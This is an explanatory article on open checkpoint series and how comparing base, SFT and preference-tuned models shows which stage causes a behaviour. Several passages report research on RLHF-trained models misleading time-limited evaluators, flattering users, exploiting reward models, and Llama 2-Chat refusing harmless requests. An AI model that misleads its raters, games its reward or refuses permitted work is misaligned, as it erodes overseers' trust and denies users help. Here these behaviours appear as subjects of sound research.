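# Released model checkpoints for studying language models before and after preference training

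## Training stages and the logic of a before-and-after comparison

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one point in training. Many developers release only the last checkpoint, or the last and the first. A few release one from the end of every stage, so outsiders can download the raw text predictor, the version trained to answer questions, and the version tuned towards answers that score well with a judge. Each later version starts from the one before it, and together they form a checkpoint series.

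Researchers use a series of checkpoints to find out when a behaviour first appeared in training. If a chat model flatters its users or invents sources, they can run the same test on every earlier checkpoint. Much of this work starts from a suspicion about preference tuning, which rewards a model for responses that raters approve of. Because raters make mistakes, this stage may reinforce bad responses that they mistakenly approve.

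### How a chat model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a large amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens.

Midtraining usually follows pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), the model still learns to predict the next token, but on a curated blend that often includes instruction data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the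 model for later stages. They then trained it on long documents to produce the base model.

A "base" model may already have been trained on chat-like data. This matters for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reports that yielding to users rose sharply in the smaller Olmo 3 model once instruction data was introduced in midtraining.

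Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used about 939,000 prompts to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 base models this way. Some prompts came from real conversations and volunteers, but other language models wrote many of the prompts and a good part of the responses.

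Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, to make responses like the better one more likely. When people do the marking, the result is human preference data. For Tülu 3, a language model, GPT-4o, rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and a random pick from the lower-scoring ones became the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter model (8B) trained on 271,409 such pairs.

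Some series end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check. Tülu 3 used roughly 30,000 prompts, consisting of mathematics problems and instructions with testable constraints. A correct response received a reward of 10 and any other response 0, regardless of any rater's opinion. Ettinger and colleagues use the label more loosely, extending the stage to general chat, including prompts with no checkable answer.

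A published checkpoint contains the model's weights, along with the tokenizer and settings needed to run them. A post-trained checkpoint normally also has a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Checkpoints don't include the training data. Lambert and colleagues published their datasets, code and reward model alongside their checkpoints, but many developers publish only the weights, and nobody can determine from the weights which examples produced them.

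### What preference tuning optimises

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in a form that most later work follows. The SFT model writes two responses to a prompt $x$, and a rater picks the preferred one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. The developer then fits a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with weights $\phi$ that scores any response $y$ with a single number. The developer assumes that the rater prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A response that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73% of the time.

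With the reward model in place, the language model trains towards this objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, $\theta$ is its weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, so the first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn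 from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

The penalty keeps the language model close to the SFT model. The reward model was trained only on responses like the SFT model's, so its scores become unreliable for very different responses. Without the penalty, the language model may also produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It needs one quantity for each response,

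$$g_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that response relative to the reference. DPO then minimises a loss on the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(g_\theta(x,y_w)-g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The symbols are as before, except that $\mathcal{D}$ now holds triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The loss falls when the preferred response has gained more than the rejected one. At the very first step the two models are identical, both values of $g_\theta$ are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every pair. (Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides each $g_\theta$ by the length of the response, because people and models alike tend to favour long answers.)

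In both methods the reference model is normally the SFT checkpoint, and the model in training starts as a copy of it. This makes comparing checkpoints convenient, because the published SFT model is also the baseline from which preference training measures the model's change. Where no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by first training on the preferred responses alone.

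### Why researchers want the "before"

The reward in these formulas is a stand-in for quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether a response is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the score that training maximises. Preference tuning raises the score. If the score fails to penalise the errors that raters miss, tuning can also raise the raters' approval without making responses more correct.

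Testing only the finished model cannot show whether preference tuning taught it to give persuasive wrong answers, because it could equally have learned this from the SFT examples or from argumentative writing on the internet. Testing the same model before and after preference tuning helps separate these causes.

Wen and colleagues made this comparison using human evaluators. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then applied RLHF. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each response, without saying which version had written it. A parallel study used programming problems. Across three set-ups, human approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, while correctness barely changed. In the set-up with a reward model built for the story task, when both versions got a question wrong, evaluators accepted the wrong answer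 41.0% of the time before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards.

These figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in an ordinary training pipeline. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story at all. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so training can reward only persuasiveness. When they re-ran the experiment with the full stories, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, and they accept the general claim that optimising for human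 feedback creates incentives to mislead. The before-and-after design is sound and worth copying, despite the flaws in this training run.

The same critique shows how an earlier checkpoint can help trace a problem to a training stage. In re-runs of the original set-up, the models came out of RLHF each giving a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers. The SFT checkpoint from the original release already answered B 88.5% of the time, which suggests that the bias at least partly predates reinforcement learning.

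Sycophancy is usually attributed to preference tuning, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers have rarely tested this explanation by comparing models with their earlier training stages.

### Splitting the difference between base and final

Suppose a series has four published checkpoints and a test gives each a score. Then

final − base = (SFT − base) + (preference-tuned − SFT) + (final − preference-tuned).

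This holds for any measure because the middle scores cancel. Each bracket is a stage contrast, meaning the difference in a measured behaviour between two neighbouring checkpoints of one series.

This example uses invented scores for two models. Each score is the percentage of test questions on which the model's answer endorses a false claim made by the user.

| Invented model | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final | Final − base |
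|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 52 | 58 | 55 | +25 |
| B | 30 | 25 | 57 | 55 | +25 |

The sum is 22 + 6 − 3 = 25 for model A and −5 + 32 − 2 = 25 for model B. Someone with only the base and final checkpoints could not tell the two models apart, and might well conclude that preference tuning had made both sycophantic. But most of the rise in model A came from SFT, when it learned to imitate example responses. In model B, SFT slightly reduced sycophancy, and preference tuning then raised it by more than the net increase of 25.

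Comparing the base model with the final model shows the net effect of post-training. Comparing the SFT model with the preference-tuned model shows what the preference stage added to a model that could already hold a conversation, and only this comparison bears on whether optimising for approval is at fault. Even if the base and final models show no difference, the preference stage may have had an effect, because a fall during SFT can offset a rise during preference training.

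Real checkpoint series show both increases and decreases. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked, across the DPO and final checkpoints of the Tülu 3 models, quirks learned from the SFT data. Some grew and some shrank, with no clear pattern, but they generally persisted.

### What a stage contrast rests on

The "+6" is the difference between two particular checkpoints, and several things limit what we can conclude from it about the effect of preference tuning.

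Chance in training can affect a before-and-after comparison. Lambert and colleagues trained their 70B SFT model three times with different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run. The average benchmark scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and they released the best model. Preference tuning with DPO then raised the average from 72.6 to 76.2, a gain of 3.6 points, compared with a spread of 2.6 points across seeds. At 8B, the seeds differed by only 0.3 points. Outside researchers cannot check how DPO would have changed the other two 70B models. Developers also choose among runs at later stages. The Tülu 3 team picked its final 8B checkpoint by its scores on two benchmarks, and Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. None of this selection targeted flattery or invented sources, and the spread across seeds could be larger or smaller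 for behaviours like those.

A contrast also depends on where the stage started. The mathematics already implies this. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal solution of the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the reference model with each response weighted up or down by its reward. (Turned round, the equation recovers an implied reward from the two checkpoints.) Take a prompt with two possible replies, one flattering and one candid, and let the reward be just enough to double the odds of flattery. These numbers are invented too. An SFT model that flatters 20% of the time ends at 33%. One that starts at 50% ends at 67%, and one that starts at 90% ends at 95%. The same raters and the same $\beta$ have produced contrasts of 13, 17 and 5 points.

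Real training departs from the ideal solution, but its result also depends on the starting model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama base model on survey answers typical of Republicans or Democrats, raising the Democratic share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then compared different next stages. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought every copy back to the middle, whereas DPO on a balanced mix left them close to where they had been. The order of stages also mattered, since DPO followed by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, exaggerated the imbalances in the data less than GRPO followed by DPO. Liu, Xu and colleagues observe that researchers cannot separate the effect of the current stage from what the model inherited if they study only one sequence of stages.

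Comparisons between released checkpoints are observational, since nobody assigned training stages to models at random. Between the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of Tülu 3, the training objective changed, but so did many of the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and the learning rate. The difference between the checkpoints reflects the combined effect of these changes. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured the public OLMo 2 checkpoints without training any models, and they likewise describe the differences between stages as observational and say they do not isolate the effect of an objective.

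An experiment would change one ingredient of training and hold the rest fixed. Liu and colleagues come close, using known data mixtures and five training paths, but their models are small and they study opinions through multiple-choice questions. Wen and colleagues also trained useful control models, which they optimised for correctness instead of the flawed score. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled the evaluators far less often. Published checkpoints seldom include such an alternative version of a training stage for comparison.

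## Llama 2: base and chat models released without the stages between them

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of base models, and Llama 2-Chat, a set of chat models made from them with a large amount of human feedback. Anyone could download both, so researchers often used the pair to study what post-training does to a language model. But Meta never released the supervised fine-tuned model that came between the two, and later developers have often not released that checkpoint either.

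### How Meta made Llama 2-Chat

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe pretraining the base models on 2 trillion tokens and starting SFT with public instruction data. Much of the third-party data lacked variety and quality, so they set aside millions of examples and paid vendors for better ones, stopping at 27,540. They then checked 180 human-written answers against the SFT model's. The model's answers were often just as good, so the team put more of its annotation effort into preference comparisons.

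For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale. Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches, with 5,561 in the first batch and 249,356 in the last. Meta used new comparisons to improve the reward models and used those to improve the chat model, which then generated responses for later batches. The new comparisons also kept the reward models accurate as the chat model's responses changed.

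Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the two aims can conflict. On held-out pairs from each model's own domain, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. Where annotators had called one response "significantly better", agreement rose to 80.7% and 94.3%, respectively. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

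The team trained five RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Up to V4 they used only rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the team fine-tunes the model on that response, much as in SFT. After V4 they added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes a response, receives a score, and shifts towards higher-scoring responses, subject to the usual KL penalty.

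"The RLHF stage" is a rather loose description of how Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models. Only the 70B model went through rejection sampling on its own responses, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the responses selected from the 70B. Part of what people call RLHF in the 7B chat model is therefore imitation of a larger model. Touvron and colleagues also write that each new RLHF version started again from "the base model", so no version from V1 to V5 continues training from the previous one. Meta also fine-tuned the model to remember an instruction over a long conversation. In another round, called safety context distillation, Meta had the model answer risky prompts under an instruction to be safe, then trained it to give those answers without the instruction.

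### What Meta published and what it kept

Meta's download page, *Llama 2 Family*, lists base and chat weights at 7B, 13B and 70B, along with Llama Guard, a separate safety model. Meta also trained a 34B version and reported its results, but withheld the weights because it had not had time to test their safety sufficiently.

Meta did not release the SFT checkpoint, the earlier RLHF versions, either reward model, or the preference comparisons. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post from the week of the release, noted that there was no sign of a reward model or a preference dataset. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* estimated that the comparisons cost about $8 million, far too much for most outside groups to repeat the work.

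### Meta's own before-and-after results

Meta tested the base and chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which measures toxic text. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative.

| Size | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, chat | Change | Toxic text, base (%) | Toxic text, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
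| 7B | 33.29 | 57.04 | +23.75 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| 13B | 41.86 | 62.18 | +20.32 | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| 34B | 43.45 | 67.20 | +23.75 | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| 70B | 50.18 | 64.14 | +13.96 | 24.60 | 0.01 |

These large improvements reflect the combined effect of all the post-training stages. To evaluate the stages in between, Touvron and colleagues mostly used reward scores. They compared their SFT and RLHF versions with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both safety and helpfulness after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Low-scoring responses became rarer from the SFT models to the later RLHF versions.

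Using the reward models as judges is circular, since training had optimised for their scores. Meta checked for this with a more general reward model trained on public comparisons, and saw no divergence. It also found that its own reward scores tracked human ratings of quality, which suggests that they reflect human approval but is little evidence that they reflect correctness. In the human evaluation against ChatGPT, Meta noticed that annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style on some factual questions that both models had answered correctly. It warns that the factual results do not measure how often either model makes things up.

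Some of the internal comparisons were better controlled. In one, Meta compared two intermediate checkpoints, trained with and without adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage. Adding the prompts raised safety scores and barely changed helpfulness scores. In another, Meta trained six variants on the same helpfulness data and between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data increased, safety scores rose, mean helpfulness stayed constant, and the models refused more harmless requests. Outsiders can't run new tests on any of these variants, such as tests for sycophancy or invented sources.

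### One equation, two unknowns

Without the SFT checkpoint, outsiders can calculate only the total change in a score from the base model to the chat model. Let $s$ be the change made by SFT and $r$ the change made by everything after it. For the 70B model on TruthfulQA, $s+r=13.96$. If the unreleased SFT model scored 70, SFT added 19.82 points and RLHF subtracted 5.86. If it scored 52, SFT added 1.82 and RLHF added 12.14. The two published scores fit both cases equally well. Since the missing score could be anywhere from 0 to 100, $r$ could be anywhere from −35.86 to +64.14.

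Testing the pair on more benchmarks or at more model sizes doesn't help separate the effects of the stages, because each new comparison adds one equation and two unknowns. Dividing $r$ into the effects of rejection sampling, PPO and the extra rounds of fine-tuning adds even more unknowns.

Comparing Llama 2-Chat with an SFT model from another source does not isolate $r$. The usual substitute was Vicuna, whose version 1.5 is Llama 2 fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared online. *IterAlign* (2024) uses it beside Llama 2-Chat and describes it as a model with supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF, trained on about 70,000 conversations from the site ShareGPT. The difference between Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna is $r$ plus the difference between Meta's SFT model and Vicuna, and that second difference is also unknown. In addition, ShareGPT collected conversations with ChatGPT, which was trained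 with RLHF, so Vicuna could have learned habits that came from preference tuning without being preference-tuned itself.

Without the SFT checkpoint, it was hard to settle an early argument about why Llama 2-Chat refused harmless requests. Users found that the model would decline to explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to kill a computer process. Interconnects reported that most of the popular theories blamed too much RLHF, and pointed to Meta's finding of refusal rates up to 27% on harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. That is a reasonable guess, because a model pushed too far towards an imperfect reward will overdo whatever the reward favours. The training data is also a likely cause. One of the two SFT examples printed in the Llama 2 paper is a refusal, in which an annotator politely lectures a user who asked for a brutal roast. Touvron and colleagues also found that false refusals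 could increase with more safety data, or when context distillation was applied to helpful prompts. These results don't show how much of the final model's caution came from imitating refusals and how much from optimising a reward. If Meta had released the SFT checkpoint, researchers could have quickly measured how often the model refused before RLHF.

### The token-shift study

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how often a base model's most probable next token matched that of its chat version. They used the 7B Llama 2-Chat to generate responses to 1,000 prompts, taking the most probable token at each step. For each position, they then gave the base model the same prompt and the chat model's response so far, and recorded where the chat model's next token ranked by probability in the base model.

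On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Lin and colleagues call the tokens ranked lower "shifted". These were mostly words related to style and safety, such as "However", "cannot", "Thank" and "sorry". The base model would usually have chosen the same factual words. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant, while its knowledge comes from the base model.

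Comparing Llama 2's base and chat models shows only that post-training as a whole caused this change. Lin and colleagues also compared two pairs in which the tuned model had gone through SFT alone. One was Llama 2 and Vicuna, and the other was the 7B base model from the French company Mistral and its Instruct version. In all three pairs, about 5 to 7% of tokens were shifted, and many of the frequently shifted tokens were the same. SFT alone can therefore produce a shift of this size and type. The study gives no reason to attribute the assistant style to preference training, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from it either. Meta's unreleased SFT model could have opened replies differently from the final one, and two models with the same share of shifted tokens can still behave differently.

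A small share of shifted tokens is also a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. The base model predicts each token after seeing the chat model's reply up to that point. If the reply starts with "You're right", agreeing with the user is the natural continuation, so the rest of a sycophantic answer could count as unshifted. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start of responses, and they list "Great", as in "Great question", among the stylistic tokens that tuned models use. Their ratings also show that a few shifted tokens can make a large difference. On a five-point safety scale judged by ChatGPT, the 7B chat model scored 5.00 and the base model with a plain question-and-answer template scored 1.57.

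Lin and colleagues then tried to get assistant behaviour from the base model without further training, using a system prompt and three example answers. The 70B base model averaged 4.74 out of 5 across six qualities, against 4.67 for the 70B chat model. At 7B, the base model scored slightly lower than the chat model, with 4.33 against 4.47. The right prompt can therefore get the base model to produce much of what looks like a product of post-training. However, Lin and colleagues adapted the system prompt from Llama 2-Chat's and modelled the examples on ChatGPT's style, so the prompt already reflected the habits of preference-tuned models.

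### Did RLHF make the outputs narrower?

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) used Llama 2 base and chat models to study variety in outputs. It compared the entropy of their next-token predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on one. Mean entropy was 1.48 for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, a gap much larger than the spread within either group. The paper concludes that the chat model cannot produce semantically diverse outputs.

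A difference between the base and chat models can't show that RLHF caused it, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a narrow set of example answers could also make a model more certain. Touvron and colleagues compared Meta's unpublished checkpoints on 10 creative and 10 factual prompts. They drew 25 responses to each prompt at a range of temperatures (the setting that controls randomness) and measured how much the responses overlapped. The RLHF versions were much more repetitive than the SFT model on factual prompts but kept more of their variety on creative ones. This suggests that RLHF itself narrowed some outputs. The test used few prompts, though, and outsiders could do little to extend it because Meta did not release the SFT model.

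Researchers disagree about whether the narrowing is a loss. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that RLHF models were worse than base models at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents. They suggest that the models organise long answers around stretches of text that recur from one attempt to the next. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute most of the reported fall in diversity to aligned models leaving out irrelevant or unhelpful material and giving longer answers that each cover more ground. On their account, a single aligned response may contain content that would be spread across several base-model responses.

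### Later pairs

Meta did the same with Llama 3.1, the starting point for Tülu 3, releasing base and Instruct versions. Many other developers do too, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that open-weight models are often released with their base model.

Recent studies show that researchers can still answer some questions with such pairs. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks for the attention heads, small components that move information between positions in a text, that lead Llama 3.1 8B to go along with a wrong answer. "I" and "you" have no stable referents in the base model, so the test states the wrong answer as a bare assertion in both models. In the later layers, the ten strongest heads had almost the same average effect in the two checkpoints, 0.118 and 0.117. In the early layers, the Instruct model's ten strongest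 heads averaged 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Two checkpoints are enough to conclude that post-training did not create the mechanism from nothing, but not to identify which stage strengthened the early heads. One difference in the input also remained, because the Instruct model kept its chat template.

Comparisons across developers are harder to interpret. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favour a person's own preferences or the norms of their culture. Post-training moved Llama strongly and Qwen mildly towards personal preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards cultural norms. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), six base models generally did better than their chat versions on specialist knowledge, but Llama 3.1 8B was among those whose chat versions lost less or occasionally gained. These results show that post-training has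 no single effect. The differences could come from the SFT data, the preference data or the order of training, and comparing only base and chat models cannot show which.

Some researchers now train the missing stages themselves. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) starts from the Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B base models and runs its own SFT and preference tuning, including versions that skip SFT. This cleanly separates the effects of each stage, but only for the paper's own training recipe, so it cannot show what happened in Meta's.

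An intermediate checkpoint can considerably change the conclusion about which training stage produced an improvement. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), a model trained with curated SFT data and then DPO was significantly better than the baseline. The SFT model alone had already made a large, significant gain, and when assessors compared it directly with the DPO version, the further improvement was too small to be statistically conclusive. Without the SFT model, a reader might have credited the improvement to the preference data.

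## Small series trained on human comparisons

To find out whether training teaches a model to exploit human raters, researchers need one checkpoint from before the model was trained on people's judgements and one from after. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat but did not release the earlier checkpoint. All of Tülu 3's stages are public, but its ratings came from GPT-4o. A language model may share some human weaknesses as a rater, such as favouring long answers, and may have others that people lack. A behaviour that increases with training on its ratings therefore shows the effect of optimising for a language model's approval, and is only indirect evidence about optimising for people's approval.

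Three smaller releases include models trained on human comparisons. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an early OpenAI project on summarising text, using Pythia, a family of open base models. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer effort to build an open chatbot. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the Beaver models, which were trained at Peking University to be both helpful and harmless.

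| | Pythia summarisation | OpenAssistant | Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | 30B | 7B |
| Human judgements | 92,858 comparisons | Rankings of replies in a corpus of 161,443 messages | 3 to 15 pairs per prompt, over three rounds |
| What people judged | Summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project | Replies written mostly by other volunteers | Responses from the model in training |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | PPO with a safety constraint |
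| Published checkpoints | SFT, reward, PPO | SFT, reward, RLHF | SFT, reward, cost, RLHF |
| First release | 2024 | 2023 | 2023 |

### Pythia: a clean series with one narrow task

The Pythia models only summarise Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries (SFT). They then trained a reward model on comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had gathered at OpenAI, and ran PPO against it. They repeated this with four random seeds at each size and list a checkpoint for every run, 36 in total. cleanrl hosts SFT, reward and PPO models at all three sizes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *pythia 6.9b* describes 154 earlier checkpoints per model, all from pretraining.

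The repeated runs let outside researchers check whether a difference between training stages is larger than the differences between seeds. This isn't possible with Tülu 3's 70B model, which has only one released SFT run.

People supplied the training comparisons, but GPT-3.5 judged the resulting summaries. It chose summaries from the best 6.9B PPO model over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO also made the summaries longer, and GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the PPO models still beat the SFT models.

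Two of the 1B runs reached a higher total reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 rated their summaries better than the human ones less than 20% of the time. The models had started omitting the spaces between words. Any reader would notice this exploitation of the reward model, but exploitation of the raters would be harder to spot.

One of the printed examples comes closer to that. A Reddit user writes that their mother's loud television woke them and that they took revenge with music that shook the walls. The 1B SFT model's summary has the user turning the television down and then up, which never happened. The PPO model's summary is more fluent but has the mother shaking the walls. The 6.9B reward model scored the SFT summary at −3.99, the PPO summary at 1.33 and the human summary at 1.34. So a summary that reversed the roles scored almost the same as a correct one. A single example can't show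 how common this is, but researchers could use the checkpoints to count such cases. They could give some readers a short time to judge summaries from both stages, and have others check every claim against the post.

Such a count would cover invented details but probably not flattery, since the models never converse with anyone. OpenAI collected the raters' judgements years before the Pythia models existed, so the raters never saw a Pythia summary. PPO could therefore have exploited a weakness in their taste only if it carried over from other models' summaries.

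### OpenAssistant: people ranking people

More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages for OpenAssistant. Some played the user and others the assistant, and volunteers then ranked assistant replies to the same message. The project combined the volunteers' rankings into one using a voting method that gives priority to the preferences with the most votes.

Kilcher and colleagues trained their reward models on those rankings, so the models learned from comparisons of human writing rather than of an SFT model's responses. The researchers suspect that this difference partly explains why their RLHF models didn't improve on SFT as uniformly as OpenAI's had. It also matters for exploitation of the reward models, because volunteers who only ranked each other's replies could neither penalise a language model's typical mistakes nor be misled by them.

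The published scores for the 30B models, built on Meta's original LLaMA, are mixed:

| Test | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Standard language-understanding tests (average) | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Elo rating from a language-model judge | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

An Elo gap of 89 points means the judge should prefer the RLHF model about 63% of the time. The judged score rose while scores on tests with checkable answers stayed flat or fell, roughly as expected if the training encouraged approval-seeking. This is weak evidence, because the judge was a language model and there is only one run of each stage.

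Human approval had also shaped the data before RLHF began. Volunteers earned points when others ranked their replies highly, so they had a reason to please raters when writing example answers. For one of its Falcon models, the project ran SFT only on the top-ranked conversations. An SFT checkpoint made this way has already learned from human preferences by imitation, so comparing it with an RLHF model would understate the total effect of those preferences.

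The lineage of the 30B models is hard to reconstruct. The configuration that OpenAssistant published for its seventh SFT version starts from an intermediate checkpoint called "super-pretrain", not directly from Meta's base model. The card for its RLHF 2 model lists no SFT checkpoint, reward model or preference data. The paper's scores are for RLHF 3. OpenAssistant publicly released a reward model, *oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b-epoch-1* (2023), but the card doesn't connect it to RLHF 2. Meta's licence prevented the project from sharing the RLHF 2 weights directly, so OpenAssistant published files that yield the weights only when combined with a copy of the original LLaMA.

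### Beaver: people judging the model's own answers

Beaver's design is the best suited to studying how training affects raters. In each of three rounds, the model in training wrote three to six responses to a prompt, and crowdworkers compared them in pairs. Dai and colleagues chose 70 workers from about 200 candidates. The workers first marked whether each response was safe in 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

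The starting point was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. From the helpfulness rankings, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model. From the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, they trained a cost model, whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. The language model then trained towards

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-\mathcal{J}_R(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{J}_C(\theta)\big].$$

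Here $\theta$ is the language model's weights, $\mathcal{J}_R$ is the average reward of its responses, and $\mathcal{J}_C$ is their average cost plus a constant that sets how strict the safety limit is. The weight $\lambda$ rises while $\mathcal{J}_C$ is above zero and falls while $\mathcal{J}_C$ is below zero, so training focuses mainly on safety until the model is safe enough, then mainly on helpfulness. Each round used the previous round's model as the reference for the KL penalty.

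After three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. The helpfulness rating rose by 364 Elo points when people judged the answers and by 245 when GPT-4 did. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time, and GPT-4 would about 80% of the time. We would expect a larger gain with people than with GPT-4 if training had adapted the model to human taste in particular, but the difference doesn't show whether that taste was sound. Dai and colleagues measured preference and safety, and neither measure shows how often preferred answers were false.

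As a control, they also asked workers for one overall preference between the first round's responses, instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and safety, and then trained with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under the two-ranking method. Workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. "Trained on human comparisons" is therefore an incomplete description of a model, because the question workers are asked changes the result.

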